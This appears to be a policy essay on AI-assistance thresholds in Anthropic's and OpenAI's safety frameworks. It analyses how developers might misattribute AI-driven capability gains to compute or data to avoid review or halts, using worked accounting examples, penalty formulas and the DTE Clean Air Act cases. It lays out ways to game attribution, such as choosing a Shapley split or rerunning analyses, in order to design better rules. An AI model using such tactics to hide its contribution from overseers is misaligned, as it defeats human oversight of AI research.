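# Strategic misattribution of AI capability gains under AI-assistance thresholds

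## What an AI-assistance threshold counts

An AI-assistance threshold is a rule that triggers a duty, such as a review, a new safeguard or a halt, when AI help with research contributes more than a set amount to a capability gain. A capability gain is an improvement in what a developer's models can do. AI systems can now help by writing training code, finding bugs in experiments and tuning the training of other models. Most safety thresholds for AI depend only on what a model can do, for example whether it could help a novice make a known pathogen. An AI-assistance threshold also depends on why the newest model is better than the previous one.

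The causes of a capability gain are hard to establish from outside because the developer holds the training logs, staffing records and experimental results that would separate one cause from another. The developer is also the party bound by the threshold. If it credits a gain to more chips, better data or gifted staff, it may stay under a limit that it would exceed under a different account of the same year. Misattribution is crediting a gain to the wrong cause, whether by mistake or on purpose. Strategic misattribution is choosing or slanting an account of causes to stay under a threshold.

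### The feedback loop

People worry about AI help with AI research because a model can help researchers find a better training method, the method yields a better model, and that model gives more help in the next round. More compute, the processing power used in training, does not lead so directly to still more compute. A developer that doubles its stock of chips gets a gain, but must then find the money, chips and electricity for the next doubling.

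OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's rules for models that could cause severe harm, warns that a major acceleration in AI research could bring new capabilities and risks faster than the company's current oversight practices can identify and mitigate them. Those risks include the loss of human control over the AI system itself. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, similarly warns that faster AI research could by itself make the other threats on the company's list, including chemical and biological weapons, "develop very quickly".

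AI speeding up AI research does not automatically lead to runaway growth. Anthropic points out that doubling the inputs to research does not necessarily double the rate of progress. Experiments still take time on scarce chips, and good ideas may become harder to find. An AI-assistance threshold is meant for the stage when AI already accounts for a large part of progress but nobody yet knows how strong the feedback loop will be. At that stage, people can still slow down, tighten security or look more closely.

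### Two texts in use

The closest working examples are companies' own safety frameworks. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, in effect since July 8, 2026, contains a threshold for "Automated R&D" (research and development). The general threshold covers AI that could take over or dramatically speed up all the work of a large team of leading researchers in fields such as energy, robotics, weapons development and AI itself. For now, Anthropic evaluates only AI research, where it expects current systems to be strongest and assessment to be easiest. It will consider the threshold met in either of two cases.

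Anthropic's threshold covers two cases. In the first, its models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at competitive cost, which the company defines as within a factor of 5. The second is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress for reasons that likely relate to automation, and it has two requirements. First, Anthropic must observe or expect a doubling in the rate of progress in aggregate AI capabilities. The new rate must be twice what the company would expect without significant AI contributions to the research, and also twice the fastest rate it has seen without them over at least three model generations. Second, it must be plausible that the doubling is "substantially attributable" to automated research or engineering, rather than to other factors such as increased headcount, compute or general productivity, such that a continuation of the trend seems likely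 to bring even greater acceleration.

Anthropic explains in a footnote what doubling the rate of progress means. Suppose that in a baseline year compute triples, and so does algorithmic efficiency, the amount of capability a developer gets from a given amount of compute. These gains multiply, so the "effective scale-up" is 3 × 3 = 9 times. Doubling the rate means fitting two such years into one, so the effective scale-up must reach something like 9 × 9 = 81 times. A scale-up of 18 times would double the multiplier but fall far short of doubling the rate.

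Anthropic calls a model that crosses the threshold "highly capable," and some of the company's duties depend on that label. If Anthropic significantly redacts the public risk report on such a model, at least one outside reviewer must examine a fuller version. If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor is close behind, it commits to delay development and deployment as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.

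OpenAI's April 2025 text sets two levels for AI self-improvement. A model is High if its impact is equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a "highly performant mid-career research ...", relative to those researchers' 2024 baseline. A model is Critical if it can recursively improve itself, which OpenAI equates with fully automated AI research. OpenAI gives two alternative indicators for Critical. The leading indicator is "a superhuman research-scientist agent". The lagging indicator is that the model causes a generational improvement, such as from OpenAI's o1 to o3, in one fifth of the wall-clock time that equivalent progress took in 2024, with that pace sustained for several months. OpenAI gives four weeks as an example of the faster pace, which implies about twenty weeks for a generation in 2024. At High, OpenAI requires security controls that meet a High standard. At Critical, it commits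 to halting further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

OpenAI's assessment of its own models went from below High to High during 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published in July, reports that none of the three GPT-5.6 models reached High. A system card is the document in which a developer reports a model's tests and safeguards. GPT-6 Astra, released on September 3, also fell short. OpenAI used five tests for that decision, described in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The model had to resolve real bugs from internal research experiments, write fast low-level code for OpenAI's own hardware, speed up the training of a small language model, improve existing open models by further training, and enter machine-learning competitions. Astra scored 78.05% on the debugging test, which drew on 41 bugs that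 had taken experienced researchers hours to days. That was below the score OpenAI treats as indicative of High.

The finding changed with OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on November 17. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) quotes the determination that GPT-6.2 Astra meets the High threshold, that GPT-6.2 Sol does not, and that Astra is the first model at that level that OpenAI has deployed externally. EconoTimes reported the same split in *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026).

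OpenAI defines its High threshold by a model's effect on the work of all its researchers, but the five tests for GPT-6 Astra measured what the model could do on set tasks. Such tests can support an estimate of that effect, but they cannot show how much of a year's improvement came from AI help. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that the company also announced it had met its goal of having an automated research intern by September 2026. The intern works under human direction and can complete clearly specified pieces of research, including some that would take a skilled researcher days. Having such an intern is compatible with rating GPT-6 Astra below High, but a regulator who heard only one of these announcements might form a very different view of how much AI was contributing from a regulator who heard only the other.

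Two proposals from outside the companies call for bans. *A Narrow Path*, a 2024 policy plan by Andrea Miotti and colleagues for preventing the development of superintelligence, includes a ban on AIs improving AIs. According to EconoTimes, California nonprofits filed a complaint in November 2026 against seven legal entities in five developer groups, asking a court to bar more capable systems and to bar AI systems from autonomously conducting or directing research into them. A ban of this kind does not require adding up index points, but it still raises the question of causes, because someone must decide whether an AI system or a person directed a piece of research. A developer could claim that a person did by pointing to nominal sign-off, which is human approval that does not change what the AI proposed and was unlikely to.

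### Why the cause is in the rule

A simpler rule would be based only on aggregate pace, meaning how fast capability improves from all causes together. Outsiders can estimate pace from a company's released models, and no developer could escape the rule by arguing about causes. But pace also rises with headcount and compute, which Anthropic sets apart in its second limb. A company that hires many more researchers or opens a much larger data centre may double its pace without any feedback loop.

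Anthropic's own numbers can be extended to illustrate this. An 81-fold effective scale-up in one year could come from 27 times more compute and the usual 3 times better algorithms, or from the usual 3 times more compute and 27 times better algorithms. In the first case, the acceleration came from buying compute, and whether it continues depends on further purchases. In the second, the next step is to find out whether the better algorithms came from a model or from another source, such as a large new research staff. There is reason to expect even faster progress the following year only if a model produced them. The attribution clause ties the trigger to that expectation.

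A clause about causes can also exclude cases where AI contributes heavily. When it issued version 3.4, Anthropic said it would not consider its threshold crossed if overall progress were constant or slowing, even if that progress were dramatically faster than it would be without advanced AI tools. It reasoned that if AI-driven acceleration merely offsets a slowdown from other causes, there could be a strong argument for expecting the trend to continue at its present rate. That is defensible for a threshold aimed at the onset of dramatic recursive self-improvement, but AI could come to supply nearly all of a company's progress without triggering this part of the threshold, so long as the total did not speed up. A drafter who cares about dependence on AI research, or about what happens once the slowdown ends, would need a rule that counts AI's contribution directly.

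OpenAI did not write a comparable list of excluded factors. It uses ordinary words to attribute gains to AI: High refers to the model's "impact", and Critical refers to a model "causing" a generational improvement. High concerns the help that researchers receive, while Critical concerns how fast better models appear. Anthropic warns against treating these as equivalent, since doubling each researcher's productivity does not necessarily double progress.

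An attribution clause leaves room for dispute about what caused a speedup. A developer whose pace has plainly doubled can still stay under the threshold if it persuades the decision-maker that something other than AI caused the doubling. Anthropic limits this by requiring only that an AI cause be plausible, but Anthropic itself judges plausibility.

### Measurement and self-certification

*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* (May 2026) criticises OpenAI's Critical level. It argues briefly that the leading indicator, a superhuman research scientist, would arrive too late to serve as a warning, and that OpenAI names no benchmark or method for recognising one. Most of the essay concerns the lagging indicator. It estimates that if "several months" means six, and progress jumps to five times the old pace and stays there, about three years' worth of progress will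 have happened before the trigger fires. Multiplication gives two and a half years, but the complaint holds. At Anthropic's doubled rate, the same six months would allow one year's worth of progress, and Anthropic may act on an acceleration that it expects but has not yet observed.

The critic's second complaint is that nobody could tell whether the condition was true. OpenAI has not defined a generational improvement, given a metric for treating one release as equivalent to another, or said how many months "several" is. Even the best-measured trend is uncertain. The critic cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI of algorithmic efficiency in pre-training (the first and largest stage of training), whose 95% confidence interval runs from 4.5 to 14.3 months, so the upper bound is about three times the lower. Recent leaps owe much to later stages of training, which researchers measure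 even less precisely. The critic concludes that a fivefold acceleration might already lie within the measurement error.

That last step goes somewhat beyond what the figure supports. A threefold uncertainty is smaller than a fivefold change but larger than a twofold one, so on this evidence Anthropic's earlier trigger, which the critic holds up as a contrast, would be harder to verify. Some of the error would cancel if a developer measured the old and new periods in the same way. Even so, a drafter faces a trade-off, because present methods are least reliable at detecting the small accelerations that would give the most warning. These figures also concern only pace, and dividing that pace among causes requires further estimation.

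The third complaint is that companies certify themselves. The critic notes that in OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5, self-improvement was the only tracked category without an external evaluator, whereas several outside bodies had tested the model in biology and cybersecurity. In September, OpenAI reported cyber tests of GPT-6 Astra by an outside firm, Irregular, but again named no outside evaluator for the five self-improvement tests. Anthropic is open to the same objection. Its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of the policy, make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate. Outside review of a redacted report becomes mandatory only after the company itself concludes that a model has crossed the threshold, although the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body within Anthropic's governance, may ask for a review earlier.

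Anthropic disclosed much of this weakness itself. It writes that its threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize" and thinks it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must supply risk analyses and whether those analyses are adequate.

The critic also objects to what the essay calls an escape hatch, OpenAI's option to adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a comparable system without comparable protection. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says the company would first confirm rigorously that the risk landscape had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, assess that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards at a more protective level. The option concerns what a developer must do after crossing a threshold and doesn't affect how anyone measures the crossing.

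The critic instead proposes a halt when a model's time horizon passes two months, as evaluated by an independent body. A time horizon, a measure from the evaluation group METR, is how long a skilled human would need to do tasks that the model completes half the time. The critic roughly estimates that a paper at a leading machine-learning conference takes two months of work. This rule would be far easier to check, and developers would gain nothing by misattributing capability gains, because the rule ignores what caused them. It therefore differs from an AI-assistance threshold, since it would stop development whether a model reached two months through compute alone or through research done by AI.

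### A worked example

Suppose a developer's best model gains 18 points on a capability index in one year. Under the rule, a review starts if more than 10 of the points gained in a 12-month reporting period are attributable to AI. The reporting period is the time over which the developer adds up gains to compare with the threshold. During the year, the developer brought new compute into use and its AI systems found new training methods, and nothing else changed. Assume for now that everyone knows what each change would have achieved alone.

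| New compute | AI-found methods | Gain in index points |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0 |
| Yes | No | 6 |
| No | Yes | 4 |
| Yes | Yes | 18 |

The but-for contribution of AI is the part of the gain that would not have happened without AI help, if everything else had stayed the same. Without the AI-found methods, the developer would still have had its new compute and would have gained 6 points instead of 18. The but-for contribution is therefore 18 − 6 = 12 points, which is over the limit and triggers the review. The progress multiplier, which is the pace of progress with AI help divided by the pace without it, is 18 ÷ 6 = 3.

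The separate effects add up to only 10 points. The other 8 come from combining the new compute with the new methods, as would happen if the AI systems had found a technique that helps mainly in very large training runs. But-for contributions count these joint points twice. The but-for contribution of compute is 18 − 4 = 14 points, and adding the 12 points for the AI-found methods gives 26, more than the model gained. Counting only what the AI-found methods would have achieved alone gives 4 points, well under the limit. The size of an AI-attributable gain therefore depends on the accounting method, and a threshold in points is undefined unless the rule also specifies that method.

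Whether this year would also meet Anthropic's acceleration test depends on progress in earlier years. For simplicity, this example assumes that equal steps on the index represent equal progress. If the developer's fastest extended pace without AI had been 12 points a year, a doubled rate would require 24, so a year of 18 would not qualify, even though AI contributed 12 of those points.

### Shading, error and ambiguity

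The crudest form of strategic misattribution is to report a false number. A developer might know from its own experiments that compute alone would have given 6 points, but tell the regulator it would have given 9. AI's but-for contribution then appears to be 9 points, which is below the 10-point limit, so no review starts. In a subtler form, the developer tries several accounting methods and adopts one that puts the AI-attributable gain at 4 points. Even if every figure in the report is accurate, the choice is strategic because the developer made it to stay under the limit.

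An honest developer could report the same 9. Developers don't repeat a full-scale training run just to see what would have happened without one ingredient, so they usually have to extrapolate the compute-only figure from smaller runs. If they estimate 9 when the true figure is 6, they have misattributed 3 points in good faith.

If the rule is ambiguous about how to treat the 8 joint points, a developer that reports 4 and a regulator that calculates 12 may agree on every fact in the table. Neither has misattributed anything, because the rule does not make either answer wrong. More data would not settle their dispute, so the drafter has to choose a method in advance. Better experiments can address honest error, while deliberate shading calls for records and checks that do not depend on the developer's good faith. If the evidence is still inconclusive, the result depends on who bears the burden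 of proof, meaning who must supply the evidence and loses if it is insufficient, and on the standard of proof, which is how probable a claim must be before the regulator accepts it. A drafter can also add a rebuttable presumption, a conclusion that the regulator may assume until the developer disproves it.

A low number alone is not enough to tell which of these happened, and a motive to shade the number is not evidence that anyone did. OpenAI's and Anthropic's published thresholds and ratings do not show that either company has credited gains to the wrong cause to avoid a duty. The November rating counts a little in OpenAI's favour, and Mowshowitz, who often criticises the company, praised it for admitting that GPT-6.2 Astra had reached High "rather than dodging". However, the admission required no new safeguards. OpenAI's framework requires only a standard of security controls for High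 self-improvement, and the company already had to meet that standard for the same model because of its biological and chemical rating. A Critical finding on self-improvement would test OpenAI's candour much more, because it would commit the company to halting development.

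## Working out when misattribution pays

Doubt about causes benefits a developer whenever the regulator has to prove the cause. In the worked example, the model gained 18 index points and the limit was 10, so by the but-for method the developer was over the limit if compute alone would have given it fewer than 8 points. The true figure was 6. Suppose the evidence narrows the compute-only figure to between 5 and 7. Every value in that range puts the developer over the limit, so the regulator wins. Now suppose the developer did the same things, but the evidence leaves anything from 5 to 12 equally likely. Only three sevenths of that range, about 43%, lies below 8, so a regulator who must show that a crossing is more likely than not will lose.

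The developer also partly controls how wide the range is. If it suspects that the compute-only figure is 6, it has little reason to pay for the experiment that would confirm this. A rule that put the burden of proof on the developer and set a high enough standard would give it a reason to run the experiment.

### What each side can see

The two sides start with very different evidence, even when the developer hides nothing it has a duty to disclose.

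| Evidence | What the developer can see | What a regulator can see without special powers |
|---|---|---|
| Logs | Which changes went into a training run, and often whether a person or an AI system proposed them first | Whatever summary the developer publishes |
| Staff | Who worked on each change and how much they relied on AI | Papers, job advertisements and remarks by former employees |
| Failed experiments | Which ideas people tried without success before an AI system found one that worked | Very little, since developers seldom publish failures |
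| Unreleased models | How capability rose from month to month | Released models, on dates the developer chose |

A regulator who sees only the successful method cannot tell how large the AI system's but-for contribution was, because that depends partly on how many experiments had already failed. If researchers had tried two hundred ideas before the system found the one that worked, they probably would not have found it soon without help, so the contribution is large. If they had only just begun looking, they might have found it themselves the following week.

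Developers and outside evaluators can disagree even about the overall pace of AI progress. Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, report that Anthropic's own benchmarking put its Mythos models on a new, higher trend line, while independent benchmarking by Epoch AI showed no recent speedup as of August 2026. They think policymakers are poorly equipped to measure the pace of these changes, and that judging the claims takes more than open letters and companies' private studies. Anthropic's figure was the one closer to a trigger, so the disagreement is no sign that the company was shading its results to stay under a threshold.

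### The break-even penalty

Let C be what it costs a developer to cross the threshold, counting delay, extra security and outside review. Let p be the probability that someone exposes a false account, and F the extra penalty that follows. A developer that is over the limit and admits it pays C. A developer that misattributes pays nothing with probability 1 − p. With probability p it pays C + F, because it must then carry out the duty it avoided and pay the penalty as well. Its expected cost is p(C + F), so misattribution pays when

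p(C + F) < C, or equivalently F < C(1 − p)/p.

A developer is exposed only if someone audits it and the auditor then proves the true cause. If C is $2 billion, the chance of an audit is 0.5, and the chance that an audit proves the cause is 0.2, then p is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. F must then reach 2 × 0.9 ÷ 0.1 = $18 billion before misattribution stops paying. Equivalently, the total bill on exposure, C + F, must be at least 1/p times the cost avoided, which is ten times in this example.

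| Chance of an audit | Chance of proving the cause once audited | p | Penalty needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | $18 billion |
| 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | $8 billion |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.4 | $3 billion |
| 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | $0.5 billion |

Ambiguity lowers the second probability, the chance that an audit proves misattribution. A regulator with a large enough budget can audit every developer every year, but if causes stay as hard to prove, the necessary penalty falls only to $8 billion. An auditor who reads every log can still fail to prove what caused a gain, either because nobody ran the experiment that would have settled it or because the rule didn't specify how to account for gains.

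Very large fines are a poor substitute for better evidence because they also expose compliant developers to large losses. Suppose a developer is under the limit and faces the same 0.5 chance of an audit, and an audit has a 0.02 chance of wrongly finding it over the limit. With an $18 billion penalty plus the $2 billion duty, its expected loss is 0.01 × $20 billion = $200 million. Better evidence makes such mistakes rarer and lowers the penalty a regulator needs to deter misattribution.

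The formula assumes that the developer knows it is over the limit, that it cares only about expected cost, and that exposure comes early enough for the duty to be worth enforcing. If exposure comes too late for a delay to serve any purpose, the developer avoids C and pays only F, so the break-even penalty rises to C/p, or $20 billion.

### Power plants and growing demand

American air-pollution law includes a program with the same structure. Under New Source Review, which Congress added to the Clean Air Act in 1977, an existing power plant needs a permit only when its operator modifies it in a way that significantly raises emissions. For sulfur dioxide or nitrogen oxides, an extra 40 tons a year counts as significant. The permit requires the operator to install modern pollution controls. Operators project their own emissions before construction, and they subtract any increase that is unrelated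 to the project and that the plant could already have accommodated. This is called the demand growth exclusion because such increases usually come from rising demand for electricity. An operator who attributes extra pollution to demand is in much the same position as an AI developer who attributes extra capability to compute.

In March 2010, DTE Energy began a $65 million overhaul of Unit 2 at its coal-fired plant in Monroe, Michigan. The day before work started, it sent the state a projection that annual emissions would rise by 4,096 tons of nitrogen oxides and 3,701 tons of sulfur dioxide, each more than 90 times the threshold. DTE attributed all 7,797 tons to demand growth, so it counted the project's own increase as zero and concluded that it didn't need a permit. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) took the company to court that summer.

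The first appeal concerned whether the EPA could challenge a projection before anyone had measured emissions from the rebuilt unit. In *United States v. DTE Energy Co* (2013), the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held 2–1 that the agency could, if the operator had broken the rules for making projections. Judge Rogers, writing for the majority, also warned that letting the agency "second-guess" projections in general would turn a system in which operators project and report into one in which they need prior approval.

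In *United States v. DTE Energy* (2017), the same three Sixth Circuit judges heard the case again and wrote three separate opinions. Judge Daughtrey called the subtraction of 7,797 from 7,797 a "thoroughly superficial calculation" and held that DTE had not met its burden of giving a factual basis for it. Before the overhaul, outages had kept the unit offline almost 20% of the time. DTE expected the work to add at least 12 days of running a year, which would itself produce more pollution. Judge Batchelder voted with Daughtrey only because the 2013 decision was binding, and declined to join any reasoning that went further. Judge Rogers, who had written that decision, dissented. The EPA could therefore continue its case, but no majority endorsed Daughtrey's account of what an operator must prove.

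The EPA's main evidence was a but-for test. Its expert, Philip Hayet, ran DTE's own forecasting model with and without the effects of the overhaul, keeping every other input the same. On Hayet's analysis, the rebuilt unit would break down less often and so produce more electricity and emissions. DTE replied that it expected high demand for coal power in 2013 because of the relative prices of coal and gas, and that it expected Unit 2 to cover for a long, planned outage at Unit 1. The Sierra Club, an environmental group that had joined the case, pointed out that DTE had told state utility regulators to expect lower demand across its whole system. Rogers thought both forecasts could be right, since demand on one unit can rise while total demand falls.

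The dissent is most useful to someone drafting an AI-assistance threshold for what it says about method. Rogers observed that the EPA could point to no regulation that required operators to run a model with and without the project, or that set how much weight they must give their own planning documents. The EPA had written in 1998 that there was "no specific test available" for separating demand growth from the effects of a change at the plant. The agency had a cleaner but-for experiment than an AI regulator is likely to get, because rerunning a power-market model costs far less than repeating a frontier training run. Even so, Rogers, one of the three judges, thought the result was legally irrelevant because the rule named no method.

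Later measurements did not settle the matter either. Emissions fell below the baseline in 2011 and 2012, which Batchelder took as proof that DTE had been right. But consumer demand had also fallen, DTE was managing the unit to keep its emissions down, and the trial court had ordered the company not to use it more than before the overhaul. The lower emissions are therefore weak evidence of what DTE should have predicted in 2010.

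EPA (2020) announced a settlement ten years after the lawsuit began. DTE agreed to pay a $1.8 million penalty, spend $5.5 million on cleaner buses, accept emission limits at Monroe, and fit controls or switch to gas at four other plants. DTE said in 2013 that it was spending $1.7 billion on modern controls at Monroe. That sum is not directly comparable to the penalty, because DTE did install those controls, so any gain from avoiding a permit in 2010 came from delay. The appeals court did not decide in either appeal whether DTE's account of the 7,797 tons was false.

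Under the regulations, a large claim about demand could also lower the chance of an audit, as well as the chance of proof. As the Sixth Circuit described the rules in 2013, an operator had to report its projection and monitor its emissions only if the increase left after the exclusion was at least half the significant amount. An operator who attributed nearly all of the increase to demand had to keep a record at most. An AI-assistance threshold would have the same flaw if the duty to report depended on the AI-attributable gain. Drafters can avoid this by basing the duty on the total gain, before the developer subtracts anything.

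### Changes in EPA policy

Officials can change p without amending the statute. In December 2017, Pruitt, then head of the EPA, told the agency's regional offices that it would not second-guess an operator's projection unless there was clear error, such as use of the wrong threshold (*New Source Review Preconstruction Permitting Requirements*, Pruitt 2017). He wrote that there was no presumption that a project had caused a later increase in emissions. Operators would use their own judgment to exclude increases for which the project was not the "predominant cause". The agency did not intend to bring new cases like the one against DTE unless measured emissions rose significantly after the work.

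Regan (2022), in *New Source Review Preconstruction Permitting Requirements*, rescinded Pruitt's policy in December 2022 without giving reasons or replacing it. Zeldin (2025), in *EPA Policy on Enforceability and Use of the Actual-to-Projected-Actual Applicability Test*, reinstated it in September 2025, arguing that operators still needed clarity and no court had provided any since 2017. Under the reinstated policy, an unsupported claim about demand carries little risk by itself, and most of the risk comes later, from measured emissions. An AI regulator that copied this approach would have a weaker check, because measuring a developer's total capability gain does not show how much of it came from AI.

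### How large penalties are in practice

A second New Source Review case against DTE companies shows how a court arrives at F. EES Coke, a DTE subsidiary near Detroit, makes fuel for steel mills. In 2014 it obtained a state permit that removed a limit on burning gas from its ovens, after concluding that the change was not a major modification. Its sulfur dioxide emissions rose from a baseline of under 2,100 tons to more than 3,200 tons in 2018, according to the Department of Justice's *Court Orders EES Coke Battery to Comply with Clean Air Act*. A rival cause was that a neighbouring steelworks had unexpectedly cut its purchases of the gas in 2016, leaving EES Coke with more to burn. A federal district court nevertheless found the company liable in August 2025, in *United States of America v. EES Coke Battery, LLC*. The court held that the demand growth exclusion did not apply, according to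 a legal commentary by jmaiden (2025).

The same court, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, set the penalty in its *Findings of Fact and Conclusions of Law* (February 2026). The judge took $70 million as a reasonable figure for what the defendants had gained by not complying, based on expert estimates of $46.4 million to $99.1 million. The judge multiplied it by 1.5 to deter future violations and subtracted $5 million for good faith, which left $100 million. In the formula, C is $70 million and C + F is $100 million, so violating the rule would break even at an exposure chance of 0.7. Including the $20 million that the defendants must also pay into local air-quality projects lowers the break-even chance to about 0.58.

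Judges could impose somewhat larger penalties. The court cited cases in which other courts had set penalties at twice the gain, which deters a violator who expects exposure at least half the time. The statutory maximum for the main violation was about $305 million, which would deter only where the chance of exposure was above 23%. At the example's p of 0.1, deterrence would require a total payment ten times the cost avoided. A legislature that borrowed the Clean Air Act's penalty provisions for an AI-assistance threshold would therefore leave misattribution profitable, unless it also made causes much easier to prove.

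### Pressures towards an honest account

Several other pressures discourage misattribution, and some can be included in the same formula. One is that late compliance often costs more. In 2013 the Sixth Circuit reasoned that an operator who underestimates emissions may have to rebuild the plant a second time, and so has good reason to project cautiously. A halt would likewise cost an AI developer more once it had built products and contracts around a model. If the duty costs $2 billion when the developer first crosses the threshold but $6 billion after exposure, the break-even penalty in the first example falls from $18 billion to $14 billion.

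Damage to reputation lowers the necessary penalty in the same way, by the value of the customers and trust a company would lose if exposed. But that damage also depends on proof, since a company will suffer if it is caught inventing figures but probably not if its critics merely prefer a different accounting method. A company can also earn credit for candour without being exposed, as OpenAI did when it rated GPT-6.2 Astra as High.

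Staff who speak out raise p. Suppose that, apart from any audit, there is a 0.2 chance that an employee reveals the true cause with convincing evidence. The developer then escapes only if both the audit and its staff fail to expose it, so p becomes 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.28, and the break-even penalty drops from $18 billion to about $5.1 billion. Such a large drop from a modest assumption is a reason to protect whistleblowers, as Fist and colleagues recommend Congress should. They also report that over 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter in July 2026 asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing automated AI development. The letter shows that many insiders worry about the subject and will say so publicly. But accusing one's own employer is much harder than signing a letter with a thousand colleagues, and employees can only reveal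 a false account if they recognise it as false.

Developers also like to tell investors how productive their AI has become. If admitting a large AI contribution is worth $500 million to a company in easier fundraising, misattribution saves it only $1.5 billion net, and the break-even penalty falls to 1.5 ÷ 0.1 − 2 = $13 billion. The lower figure applies only if the company cannot give investors one account and the regulator another.

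### Shading without a lie

So far this section has assumed that the developer knows the truth and weighs whether to hide it. Developers probably often shade the truth without ever making such a deliberate choice. *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)*, an essay about proposals to ban artificial general intelligence, compares vague AI rules with tax law. Multinationals arrange their affairs right up to the line between avoidance and evasion, and can show with audited books that they stayed on the legal side. The essay predicts that companies' lawyers would map the grey areas of a vague AI ban in the same way. Its figure for how much companies get away with, "maybe 80%" of what the law meant to prevent, is a guess, but the mechanism is familiar from many areas of regulation.

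In the worked example, a developer could report the stand-alone figure of 4 points, the but-for figure of 12, or 8, which splits the joint points evenly between AI and compute. All three are defensible, but only 12 exceeds the limit of 10. A finance or policy team that has to choose one could choose 8 without deceiving anyone, and may sincerely think it the fairest. A regulator who wants a review has a similar reason to find 12 the most natural.

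Uneven checking has a similar effect. Suppose the AI-attributable gain is above the limit, but any single honest analysis has a 30% chance of putting it below. If the team accepts any low result but orders a fresh analysis after a high one, up to three analyses in all, its chance of ending with a low figure is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. This can happen without anyone falsifying anything, and each analyst could defend their own work.

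Some beliefs in the power-plant cases may have been just as sincere. The EPA contended that DTE had relied on its principal environmental engineer's belief that replacing boiler components of this kind could not increase emissions. The agency called the belief unsubstantiated, which does not mean it was insincere. In the EES Coke case, a state agency had approved the permit, and the judge found that the defendants apparently "earnestly believed" their emissions were lawful. They were still liable, because the Clean Air Act does not require the government to prove intent.

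A bigger F does little to reduce sincere shading, since people who believe their own account don't expect anyone to expose it. It may make them more careful, or make them look harder for an account that keeps the company under the limit. Setting the accounting method before anyone knows the results and requiring the team to report every analysis it ran would do more. In the example, the team could no longer choose between 4, 8 and 12, and a regulator would see the two high results that came before the low one.

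## Testing credit given to compute or data

Compute and data are convenient explanations for capability gains because both have usually grown. A developer that trained its newest model on three times as many chips, with a larger and cleaner body of text, can produce invoices that no regulator will doubt. But the invoices don't show how many index points came from the extra chips and text.

### Three accounts of the same year

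In the worked example, new compute alone added 6 points, AI-found methods alone added 4, and both together added 18, with a limit of 10. Anyone who divides the 18 points between the two causes has to decide which to count first.

If compute is counted first, it raises the index from 0 to 6. The AI-found methods then raise it from 6 to 18 and get credit for 12 points, which is their but-for contribution. If the AI-found methods are counted first, they raise the index from 0 to 4, and compute gets credit for the remaining 14 points. The credits add up to 18 in either order, and the 8 joint points go to whichever cause is counted last.

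The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a jointly produced total, averages what each cause adds across every possible order, which removes the need to choose one. For AI that is (12 + 4) ÷ 2 = 8 points, and for compute (6 + 14) ÷ 2 = 10.

| Account | Credit to AI | Credit to compute | Does a review start? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI counted last | 12 | 6 | Yes |
| AI counted first | 4 | 14 | No |
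| Average of both orders (Shapley value) | 8 | 10 | No |

A rule that doesn't specify how to divide credit lets the developer choose the result, and a developer that chose the average could cite respectable precedents. In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) divided improvements in image classification among compute, data and algorithms using the Shapley value, which averages each factor's contribution over every order in which the factors can be added. Most of their estimates for compute fell between 30% and 55%. They needed this method because their model was nonlinear, so they could not get the shares directly from its coefficients.

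Someone with a motive to beat the rule can exploit the Shapley value, because the result depends on how many lines the account has. Suppose the developer splits "new compute" into chips and the power supply that runs them, each useless without the other. This creates six possible orders instead of two. AI is credited with the joint points only when it comes last, which happens in two of the six, so its average falls to (4 × 4 + 2 × 12) ÷ 6, or about 6.7 points. Splitting the AI line has the opposite effect. If it is divided into four pieces that all need one another, AI's total rises to 10.4 and a review starts. The but-for figure stays at 12 however the compute is divided, provided the rule removes all the AI help at once.

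But-for accounting can also favour the developer when two causes overlap, for instance because both fix the same weakness in the model. Suppose compute alone would add 12 points, AI-found methods alone would add 11, and together they add 18. AI gets 6 points if it is counted last and 11 if it is counted first, so this time a review starts only if AI is counted first. A drafter can cover both situations by basing the trigger on the larger of the two figures. That would be a harsh way to share out credit, but the threshold is only meant to identify years in which AI help was large enough to deserve a closer look, so the shares don't have to add up to the total.

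### What research can say about the split

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) fitted a formula to published results from roughly two hundred models. The fitted trend implies that algorithmic improvements between 2014 and 2023 were worth as much as a 22,000-fold increase in compute. Actual compute grew about a million-fold, so it accounted for slightly under two-thirds of the combined growth on a logarithmic scale.

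They also calculated Shapley values for pairs of models, and the results depend heavily on the baseline. For the gains from a 2012 recurrent network to OpenAI's GPT-3, algorithms get 19% of the credit and scaling up models and data gets the rest. If the baseline is instead a 2018 transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, algorithms get 7%. A developer that can choose its own baseline could therefore cut the credit for algorithms by more than half without changing the accounting method.

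Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find the 22,000-fold gain experimentally. They removed improvements from small language models one at a time and measured how much extra compute the models then needed. The improvements they tested accounted for less than a 10-fold gain. Adding estimates from other papers for untested improvements still left the total under 100-fold.

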